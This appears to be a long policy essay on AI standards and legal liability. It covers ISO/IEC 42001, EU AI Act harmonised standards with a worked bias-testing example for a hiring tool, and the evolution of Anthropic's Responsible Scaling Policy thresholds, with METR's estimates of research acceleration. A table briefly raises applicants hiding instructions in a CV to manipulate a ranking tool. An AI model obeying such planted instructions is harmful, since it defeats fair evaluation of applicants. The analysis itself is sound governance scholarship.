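The developer has to choose the 2% threshold, which ISO/IEC do not supply, based on the task, the context and good practice. It should normally do so at the start of a project, but it can wait until development and take the system's baseline performance into account. A developer could therefore see how its guard performs and then set a threshold that the guard will meet. Even so, the document would be more useful to a court than a management certificate, because it links a named test to a written threshold, a documented dataset and a result.

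### Good records and dangerous products

Management standards have advantages for a technology that changes this fast. A company can add a new danger to its risk assessment the week it learns of it, whereas the TS 22440 committees were still working on drafts two years after the technical report. A sole trader and a multinational can use the same document. Certifiers can audit companies now, even for risks that nobody knows how to measure. Certification could greatly improve a company that has never asked who approves its AI systems or what happens after a complaint.

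But a company can keep excellent records about a dangerous product. The lenient chatbot company in the earlier example has a complete file that lists no unacceptable risks, because it defined acceptable risk loosely enough to include the problem. Its stricter competitor has to explain a failed assessment and a costly repair. If customers and courts look only at the certificate, companies have a reason to set loose limits.

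The file behind the certificate is better evidence than the certificate itself of whether the company took due care. It shows what the company knew and when, which controls it rejected and why, and who accepted the remaining risk. Suppose a pharmacist's review of every recommended dose would have cost $200,000 a year and prevented ten serious injuries. If the file shows that the company decided against the review, the company could lose a negligence case because of it, even with a certificate.

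A safe harbor that required only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would protect both chatbot companies equally. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting the limit on wrong doses themselves. If they don't know enough to choose a number, they could require each company to publish its limit and its reasons, and let a court decide whether a reasonable company would have chosen that limit.

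## EU harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems and leaves most of the technical detail to standards organisations. A company that follows the resulting standards gets a presumption of conformity, which is the nearest thing in the Act to a safe harbor. The standards that have appeared so far are more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 about tests and records, but they leave each company to decide how much harm is acceptable.

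### From a sentence in the law to a citation

Article 17 of the Act requires a provider (the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name) to have procedures for testing a high-risk system before, during and after development. It must also decide how often to run the tests. A company could read this as one test a year or one an hour, and could call almost any result a success.

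The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on May 22, 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC hold an enquiry, in which the national standards bodies of 34 countries collect comments and vote. The committee then revises the text, and the national bodies normally vote again.

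CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on quality management, *prEN 18286* (2025), went to enquiry in October 2025. The final vote closed on June 11, 2026, according to CEN's *EN 18286* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists July 12 as the adoption date.

At that point EN 18286:2026 was a voluntary document like any other standard. The Commission still had to check that it matched the request and the Act. On October 14, 2026, nearly three years and five months after the request, the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. It was the first AI Act standard to be cited. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

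### What the presumption gives a provider

Article 40 of the Act creates the presumption. Suppose an authority doubts that a hiring tool keeps adequate logs. If the provider can show that it followed a cited standard on logging, the authority has to prove that the logs are inadequate anyway. If no such standard exists, the provider has to explain why its logs satisfy the Act. The presumption is valuable because a breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

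Standards can also spare a provider an outside assessment. A company that sells biometric identification systems may assess its own product only if it has applied harmonised standards, or specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements. Otherwise it needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has approved. Providers of hiring tools assess their own systems whether or not they apply standards.

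Companies do not have to use the standards. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 gives the example of a company that makes AI fall detectors and uses its own technical solution. It must document that solution and supply objective evidence that the solution meets each legal requirement. If the standards organisations fail to deliver the standards, the Commission can write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity.

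The presumption gives providers limited protection, even from regulators. An authority can order a provider to fix or withdraw a system that complies with the Act if it finds the system dangerous. The presumption also doesn't directly affect claims for damages, including those under the revised Product Liability Directive. The EU's Court of Justice had already limited an older presumption in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016).

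In that case, a builder had used crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under a youth centre in Dublin. Pyrite in the stone swelled, the floors and ceilings cracked, and the builder had to pay for the repairs. A harmonised standard covered this kind of stone, and EU law presumed that products which met the standard were fit for use. The Court held that the presumption was meant to help products move between member states, and that it did not bind an Irish court deciding under ordinary sales law whether the stone was of merchantable quality.

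If a hiring tool wrongly rejected an applicant, the applicant would probably sue the employer for discrimination, since the Product Liability Directive does not cover purely financial loss. Under EU equality law, once the applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. The employer could point out that the tool's provider followed a harmonised standard, but that would not explain why the tool rejected this applicant.

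### What EN 18286 covers

The reach of the presumption depends on Annex ZA, a table that matches clauses of the standard to articles of the Act. In the October 2025 draft, which may differ in places from the published standard, the table covers nearly all of Article 17, including the provider's compliance strategy, design controls, testing, data management, incident reports, records and division of responsibilities. It also covers the basic duty to draw up technical documentation and the duty to monitor systems after sale.

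According to CEN-CENELEC, the presumption comes only from the clauses listed in the table, and it lasts only while the Official Journal lists the standard. Other EU laws may apply to the same product. The table's entry on risk management applies only if the provider uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9, and EN 18286 does not explain how to build one. CEN-CENELEC also state that the standard does not cover Article 17(2), which lets a provider fit its quality management to its size.

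The table below omits data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity because JTC 21 is writing other standards for them. The questions in the right-hand column are examples.

| Standard | Subject | Articles of the Act | A question for the provider of a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 (cited) | Quality management | 17 and 72 | Who may approve a new version of the tool? |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | How many suitable applicants may the tool wrongly reject? |
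| prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | Quality of datasets, and bias | 10 | Did the training data include enough disabled applicants? |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | Can a recruiter see why someone ranked low, and overrule the tool? |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Does a different page layout change an applicant's rank? |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Can an applicant reach the top by hiding instructions in a CV? |

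CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* calls the standard one of the first building blocks, which is more accurate than its claim that the standard "changes everything". A provider that follows EN 18286 perfectly has good grounds to say that it manages quality as the Act requires, but it gets no presumption that its tool ranks people fairly.

Even the presumption for Article 17 may be open to argument. As adopted in 2024, Article 40 applies the presumption for high-risk systems to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and the European Commission's standardisation request described it with reference to Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 is outside both ranges, among the duties of providers. The Commission evidently expects its citation of EN 18286 to have some effect, but an authority contesting a provider's quality management could argue that the presumption does not cover Article 17.

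### Required limits without numbers

The clause on testing in the October 2025 draft is much more specific than Article 17. A provider must write a test plan that includes "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, so a team that tested without deciding what would count as failure would not comply. The provider must also describe the test conditions so that someone else could repeat the test, and translate the law into system requirements that are complete, unambiguous and possible to check.

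But the draft sets no limits of its own. The words "other suitable and verifiable measures" also allow criteria without numbers, which makes sense for some requirements. For example, a provider might test whether recruiters can correctly explain a ranking after reading the instructions.

Article 9 of the Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. A company that chose a threshold to fit its results after seeing them would break this rule. Under ISO/IEC 42001, however, the company could revise its threshold and record the change.

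JTC 21 took the same approach to risk. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of prEN 18228 that went to enquiry in May 2026, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Providers must have a policy for setting the criteria, criteria for each residual risk and for all residual risks together, and a file that records the work. The draft covers harm to people, not risks to the company. It treats some deliberate misuse as foreseeable, whereas ISO 21448 excludes deliberate abuse.

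Objective evidence, which CEN-CENELEC define as data that support the existence or truth of something, cannot establish how much error is acceptable. For example, data can show how many suitable applicants a tool rejects, but not how many it should be allowed to reject.

### What the provider of a hiring tool has to decide

Suppose a company sells warehouse employers a tool that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. The figures in this example are hypothetical.

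The provider starts with the tool's intended purpose and the misuse it can foresee. Employers are supposed to read every application, but a busy employer may reject everyone the tool ranks low, so the provider can't assume that recruiters will catch the tool's mistakes.

Next the provider looks for hazards. The tool might mark people down for gaps in their employment, which would hurt women who had taken maternity leave and people who had been ill. For risks to fundamental rights, the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 lists several factors for rating severity: the nature and strength of the harm, the number of people affected, whether anyone can put it right, and whether it falls on children or others who are especially at risk. A rejected applicant can apply elsewhere, but that is little help if every warehouse in the area uses the same tool. Most applicants would also never learn why they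 were rejected. The provider might reasonably rate the severity as high, even though nobody is physically hurt.

The provider then chooses two limits. The tool may miss no more than 12% of suitable applicants, and the miss rate for women may be no more than 3 percentage points above the rate for men. It tests the tool on 2,000 suitable men and 2,000 suitable women. The tool misses 160 of the men (8%) and 210 of the women (10.5%). The overall rate is 9.25% and the gap is 2.5 points, so the tool seems to meet both limits.

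The measured gap is only an estimate, however. An approximate upper bound on the true gap, at 95% confidence, is

d + 1.645 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here d is the measured gap, p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of men and women. The square root is 0.0092, so the upper bound is 0.025 + 1.645 × 0.0092, or about 4 percentage points. The provider has therefore not shown that the gap is below 3 points. Showing this would take about 18,000 suitable applicants of each sex if the measured rates stayed the same.

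A small gap is even harder to demonstrate for smaller groups. Suppose the test data include only 150 suitable applicants with disabilities, and the tool misses 10% of them and 10% of 4,000 others. The measured gap is zero, but the upper bound on the true gap is again about 4 points. The provider would have to collect more data, accept a weaker claim or find another kind of evidence, such as a review of the features the tool uses. The draft of EN 18286 sets no confidence level or sample size, so the provider also has to justify its choice of each.

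The provider also has to justify how it decides which applicants are "suitable". If it labels applicants as suitable because employers hired similar people in the past, a tool that copies past discrimination will get an excellent score. It would be better to have a panel of recruiters assess each application without seeing names or dates, though this would be slow and expensive for 36,000 applications.

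The 3-point limit is the hardest to defend. If 10,000 suitable women apply through the tool each year, a 3-point gap means 300 of them miss an interview they would have had if the tool had treated them like men. The provider could argue that human recruiters do worse, if it has evidence. But if it could cut the gap to 1 point by removing employment dates from the data, with little loss of accuracy, it would struggle to explain why it hadn't. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, before they turn to other controls and to instructions and training for users, so a warning in the manual for employers to watch for bias would not be enough.

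The people at risk may have no say in any of this. The draft of EN 18286 states only that providers "should consider" consultation, although the accompanying example, about recruitment, describes consulting workers and their representatives as "essential". In a standard, "should" marks a recommendation, so a provider that consulted nobody could comply with the draft.

### Who judges whether a risk is acceptable

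Article 9 requires the residual risk of a high-risk system to be "judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who makes this judgment, and the EU institutions disagreed about how to make it. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible". Parliament wanted the remaining risk to be "reasonably" judged acceptable.

Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino defended Parliament's version in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023). They thought that "as far as possible", read narrowly, was unworkable, and that a reasonableness test would let providers weigh costs and benefits. They drew on negligence law and EU rules for medical devices. They also wanted guidance from regulators and real input from the people affected, because deciding which risks are acceptable is partly a value judgment.

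The final text differs from both versions. It drops "reasonably" and requires risks to be reduced as far as technically feasible. On a strict reading, the provider of the hiring tool would have to pay a trained person to reread every rejected application, because that is feasible, even if it cost more than the tool saved. On a reading closer to the Hand formula, the provider could weigh that cost against the number of wrongful rejections that rereading would prevent. The draft of prEN 18228 tells the provider to set its own criteria, which leaves this disagreement unresolved.

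Some people object to the idea of an acceptable rate of harm to fundamental rights. EU equality law sets no permitted percentage of discrimination. If a neutral-looking practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, it is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A 1-point gap caused by penalising maternity leave may therefore be unlawful, even though a 5-point gap may be lawful if it comes from a necessary test of heavy lifting. The provider needs to know the cause of the gap as well as its size. An annex of the CEN-CENELEC draft covers fundamental rights, including how protection varies and how to set criteria for interferences with rights. A court would still apply equality law, whatever criteria a provider writes.

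A provider that follows prEN 18228 could also still be liable for a defect it failed to discover. In the draft standard, "state of the art" means what people in the field currently accept as good practice, which is not necessarily the latest research. The Product Liability Directive's defence for undiscoverable defects is stricter, so following the standard would not be enough to secure it.

### Numbers from sector standards

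Bisconti and Galisai's proposal to set limits in separate documents for each sector would fill part of this gap. The idea suits medicine, where a committee on breast cancer screening could compare how often an AI system and radiologists miss tumours, then set a limit for systems that do the same job.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, states that the Commission should promptly request standards that combine the Act with EU laws on particular products, such as medical devices. The aim is to reduce duplicate testing and paperwork, and the regulation does not ask for numerical risk limits. Hiring tools would not benefit, because they are high-risk due to how they are used and no EU product law covers them, so someone would have to request a hiring standard separately.

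American federal guidelines from 1978 provide a precedent for a numerical limit in hiring. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of discrimination if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. This rule would be far more lenient than the provider's own limit if it were applied to the suitable applicants in the example. The tool recommends 92% of suitable men, so it could recommend as few as 73.6% of suitable women and still pass. It would then miss more than a quarter of suitable women, compared with 8% of suitable men.

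A judge could check compliance with the four-fifths rule in minutes, but compliance does not show whether the provider could have done better at little expense. Under *Lohr*, strong protection requires that the government has weighed the competing interests. Citation in the Official Journal does not by itself meet that condition. When the Commission cites a standard that lets the provider set the limit, it has reviewed the provider's method but has not weighed how many wrongful rejections society should accept.

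### The delay and its effects

The first standards were due in April 2025, and JTC 21 missed that date by a wide margin. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025), the board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's work adopted two decisions that autumn to help the committee deliver. CEN and CENELEC also announced that a small group of experts could finish the most delayed drafts, and that they could publish a standard after a successful enquiry without a second vote. Skipping the second vote saves months, but it gives national bodies one fewer chance to reject a text after the committee has changed it.

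Lawmakers then postponed the duties. In Regulation 2026/1744, they gave late standards and late preparations by national authorities as reasons why complying with the Act had become a heavier burden than expected. The deadline for high-risk uses such as hiring moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). AI in products already covered by EU safety laws has until August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards, but the final law uses fixed dates.

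Without the postponement, providers of hiring tools would have had to comply more than ten weeks before the Commission cited the first standard. They would have had to justify every measure themselves, which would have been hardest for small companies. Lawmakers separately let all small and medium-sized enterprises use a simplified form of quality management, which the Act had previously reserved for the smallest companies.

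The postponement disadvantages the people the Act is meant to protect. Until December 2027, an authority cannot fine the provider of a hiring tool for failing to manage risk under Article 9, and someone the tool harms cannot rely on a breach of that article. Other laws, including equality law, still apply. EN 18286 also has little legal effect for now. A provider can follow it and use the resulting records as evidence of care, but the high-risk duties that the presumption would help it meet do not apply yet.

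The fixed dates also mean the standards could be late again. If the Commission has not cited a risk management standard by December 2027, providers will still have to comply with Article 9, using either an uncited standard or a method of their own.

### Private committees and public law

CEN and CENELEC are private associations, but their harmonised standards can become part of EU law. In *James Elliott*, the Court of Justice held that this happens once the Commission has published a standard's reference, so the Court may interpret the standard. The Commission has since checked standards more strictly before publishing their references.

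Two nonprofits asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel. The Commission refused because the standards were under copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people need to be able to read the law that affects them. After this ruling, someone rejected by a hiring tool would have a strong case for access to EN 18286. But the ruling concerned finished standards, which do not show who argued for a requirement or what the committee rejected.

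Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Commission that JTC 21 published neither minutes nor a list of participants, and that confidentiality rules bound those who took part. The Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency was a key principle of standardisation and part of a mandatory code of conduct, which participants hear about at the start of each meeting. However, outsiders cannot learn from a code of conduct who the participants are.

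The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The complaint also argued that the Commission had not ensured a balanced mix of interests, according to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry in September 2025. In her letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked about the Commission's own role because her office has no authority over private standards bodies. On November 27, 2026, she asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), but the Commission does not have to comply.

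Companies have good reasons to take part in this work, since their engineers know how the systems fail and what a test costs. But companies also benefit from lenient requirements, and a union or disability group may be unable to pay someone to attend technical meetings for three years. A one-sided committee can do only limited damage while the standards leave risk limits to providers. If JTC 21 or a sector committee starts writing limits that bring legal protection, a court will want to know what evidence the committee had and whose interests it considered, and the court may be unable to find out without minutes.

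## Capability thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The standards for the EU's AI Act do not cover catastrophic risks from general-purpose models, so developers have set their own limits. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The early versions tied specific safeguards to defined levels of model ability. Anthropic has since dropped much of that detail, for reasons that matter to anyone who wants to write such limits into law.

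### If-then commitments

Each early commitment had four parts. The first was a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The second was a test of new models against that threshold. The third was a stricter set of safeguards for any model that crossed it, and the fourth was a rule that the company could not go ahead until those safeguards were in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels".

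Anthropic called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to know what models several generations away would need.

With this design, a company can promise expensive safeguards years before anyone knows whether they will be needed, and pay for them only if they are. A court could check such a promise by comparing the test results, the release date and the safeguards in place on that date. But the design depends on tests producing clear results before a stronger model arrives.

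The first policy included a safety buffer so that no model would cross a capability threshold unnoticed between rounds of testing. The tests were supposed to leave a sixfold margin below each threshold, measured in effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Nobody could predict abilities precisely enough to do this. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and dropped the sixfold figure in version 2.0.

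### Three versions of one threshold

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Version 1.0 had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Version 2.0 reduced this to a checkpoint that prompted more testing, and added a threshold for AI research.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
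|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Replicate and adapt autonomously | Significantly advance AI development | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress |
| When to test | Every three months | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of improvements made after training | No fixed trigger, but a report on risks every three to six months |
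| How to decide | Tests chosen in advance | A case that the model is far enough below the threshold | A determination by Anthropic |
| Consequence | A stricter safety standard applies automatically | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Company plans and industry recommendations, with a duty to delay only in some competitive situations |

Anthropic had practical reasons for the 2024 changes. Testing every three months had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly, and tests written in advance could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early. Anthropic also decided that a model with the level of autonomous replication it had first considered would not need ASL-3 safeguards. The original threshold was precise, but Anthropic came to think it was in the wrong place. A sceptic could reply that a company will always find reasons to move a threshold as its models approach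 it.

Version 2.0 required the people who wanted to go ahead to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. In version 3.4, Anthropic considers the AI research threshold met "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds. Unclear evidence was therefore a reason for caution under the older wording, while the newer wording lets the company continue until it makes that determination.

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8, 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) still called it the latest version on November 6.

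### A biology test that could not settle the question

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. It explained that fixed capability levels had been "far more ambiguous" than it anticipated. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it.

Its example was biology, where Anthropic's models could by then pass most of the knowledge tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing such a test doesn't show that the risk is high either. A model may answer questions about a virus correctly and still be little help to an amateur who has to grow it, keep it alive and avoid contaminating it.

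A laboratory experiment with real people would be better evidence, and Anthropic supported an extensive one. The results were ambiguous too, partly because developers release stronger models before such studies finish. If a trial takes nine months and a new model comes out every three, the tested model is three generations old when the trial ends. A negative result would then be weak evidence about the current model, though a positive one would still be a warning.

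Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards while it was still unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold, activating ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025. It found that ASL-3 was feasible at reasonable cost, and that the policy had led it to develop better classifiers for blocking dangerous content. The uncertainty was a bigger problem outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but being unable to rule out a crossing was a weak argument for new laws.

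Anthropic said it also rewrote the policy because politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and because a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

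### What replaced the fixed levels

Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, such as the "strong argument" discussed earlier. It uses the recommendations to guide its planning and lobbying but does not promise to follow them if its competitors do not.

Some of the public goals on Anthropic's roadmap describe an activity rather than a result. One was to launch "moonshot" security research projects, which are ambitious and possibly unconventional. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched them, marked the goal as achieved and set more detailed goals for the projects. A company can meet a goal of launching projects without becoming any harder to hack. Anthropic may also change its goals, though it intends to avoid lowering one merely because it cannot reach it.

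The Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months, are more demanding. In each one, Anthropic must set out its evidence about what its models can do, its safeguards, the remaining risk, and whether it thinks it has crossed any threshold. It must also explain why the benefits justify the risk and describe any notable departures from the practices in the previous report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers posing similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve the report.

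These reports, like the file supporting an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, give a court evidence of what the company knew and how it reasoned. But a developer can publish a report that describes a high risk and still release the model without breaking the policy.

### What doubling the rate of progress means

The AI research threshold has the clearest number in the current policy. If AI systems greatly speed up AI research, all the other dangers could arrive before people can prepare for them.

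One way to meet the threshold is for models to be able to replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has three conditions:

1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities overall to improve at twice the earlier rate.
2. The earlier rate is both the one Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
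3. It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in an ordinary year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so at double the rate effective compute grows 81 times in one year, not 18 times. More generally, if ordinary growth is g and progress runs at r times the ordinary rate, a year's growth is

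g^r

If the supply of chips doesn't speed up and computing power still grows threefold in a year, algorithms have to become 81 / 3 = 27 times as efficient in that year. Since 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, that is three ordinary years of progress on algorithms in one.

The researchers have to speed up even more, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR but was writing for herself, assumes that researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter about equally. In her simple model, progress on algorithms then rises with the square root of labor, so doubling or tripling its speed takes four to nine times as much labor. She raises her estimate to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find. A company's researchers could therefore become several times as productive and the company could still be below the threshold.

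Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity, which by Cotra's reasoning are very different thresholds. Version 3.1, released in April, specified that it meant overall progress.

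In version 3.4, in July, Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that such a trend might continue without speeding up. Anthropic acknowledges in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". By then, it had published three versions of the wording in less than five months.

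### The estimates of November 2026

In an external review in May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR particularly criticized a staff survey on the use of models for its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting reliable answers to such questions.

In its public August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic expressed less confidence in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been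 more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

METR published its own estimate the same day, after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

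Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The table applies the formula above to these ratios, assuming ordinary growth of ninefold a year. METR measured index scores, not effective compute, so the last column only illustrates how much a small change in the ratio matters.

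| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate | Growth in effective compute in one year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's lowest alternative | 1.1 | 11 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 22 times |
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 | 65 times |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2.0 | 81 times |
| METR's highest alternative | 2.9 | 585 times |

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the researchers were confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

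In early November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 the company told them it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published a document saying that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

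### A number that still needs judgment

The policy does not say how to apply the threshold to an uncertain estimate. On METR's index, the best estimate was 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the best estimate has to reach 2, Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. If the company has to be 95% sure that it has crossed, it fell well short. But if it has to act unless it can rule out a doubling, it had clearly crossed. The last reading is the most sensible for a warning about a severe danger, and it is also the closest to the burden of proof in version 2.0.

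The ratio also depends on the baseline. METR used average progress from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. The policy requires a baseline that had no significant help from AI, and Anthropic's engineers were probably already getting some help by 2025. If so, the true baseline is slower and the ratio higher. However, the policy uses the fastest sustained stretch of progress, which might be faster than METR's average and so lower the ratio.

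The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, so an outsider who could see only public models would have reached a lower number. The index also mostly covers tasks with clear answers, while the policy refers to AI capabilities overall, including work whose quality is hard to score.

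The words "or expect" also require a judgment about the future. This is useful because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after it has happened, and a company that waits for proof will have little time to prepare. But no measurement in November could show whether an expectation about next year was right. Anthropic used the words to declare the threshold met early. A less candid company could have used the same uncertainty to delay the decision, and an outsider would have struggled to prove it wrong.

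Even so, the number was useful. METR could calculate 1.97 from Anthropic's figures and object to "not yet by a factor of 2". It could not have objected so precisely to a claim that acceleration was "moderate". Cotra compared METR's public findings with the policy, without seeing the redacted evidence, and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold four days before the company announced that it had.

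The consequences of crossing the AI research threshold are less clear. Under the policy, an outside expert must review a Risk Report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. But the threshold concerns the acceleration of a company's research as a whole, not a single model, and Anthropic based its determination on models it had yet to build. It is therefore uncertain whether any model it had in November was "highly capable" and whether outside review was required. METR had reviewed the August report anyway.

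The statement to investors may carry more legal weight than the policy. American securities law makes a company liable for material false statements in the documents it files to sell shares, whereas the Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. But only investors who lose money can bring those claims, so someone harmed by an AI model would still have to prove negligence.

### The dispute over version 3

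Critics of the new policy can point out that version 2.2 required Anthropic to hold back a model that crossed a threshold until it had adequate safeguards. Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay in only two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has fallen behind their level of safety. Both depend on what Anthropic believes about other companies, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply.

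The new policy is also harder to enforce through a lawsuit. A claimant could once have tried to show that Anthropic released a model without a safeguard its policy required. Now the claimant would have to show that a long argument about risk was weak, and Anthropic's experts would defend that argument.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that developers will keep to their thresholds. He expects that if a model technically crosses one but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss. He wants them to honor a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, since otherwise the commitment does little. Anthropic's November announcement is some evidence against his prediction, because the company could have pointed to METR's 1.9 and waited, but it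 declared the threshold met. However, the announcement did not oblige Anthropic to stop work, so the company had less reason to avoid making it than it would have had under the old policy.

Defenders reasonably answer that if the security a higher level requires is currently impossible, promising it is misleading, because everyone can foresee that the company will break or rewrite the promise. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose. Publishing the gap between what a company can do and what safety would require is more honest. The early numbers, such as the sixfold buffer, were also less exact than they looked. A court that used the buffer to measure due care would have relied on a prediction nobody could make.

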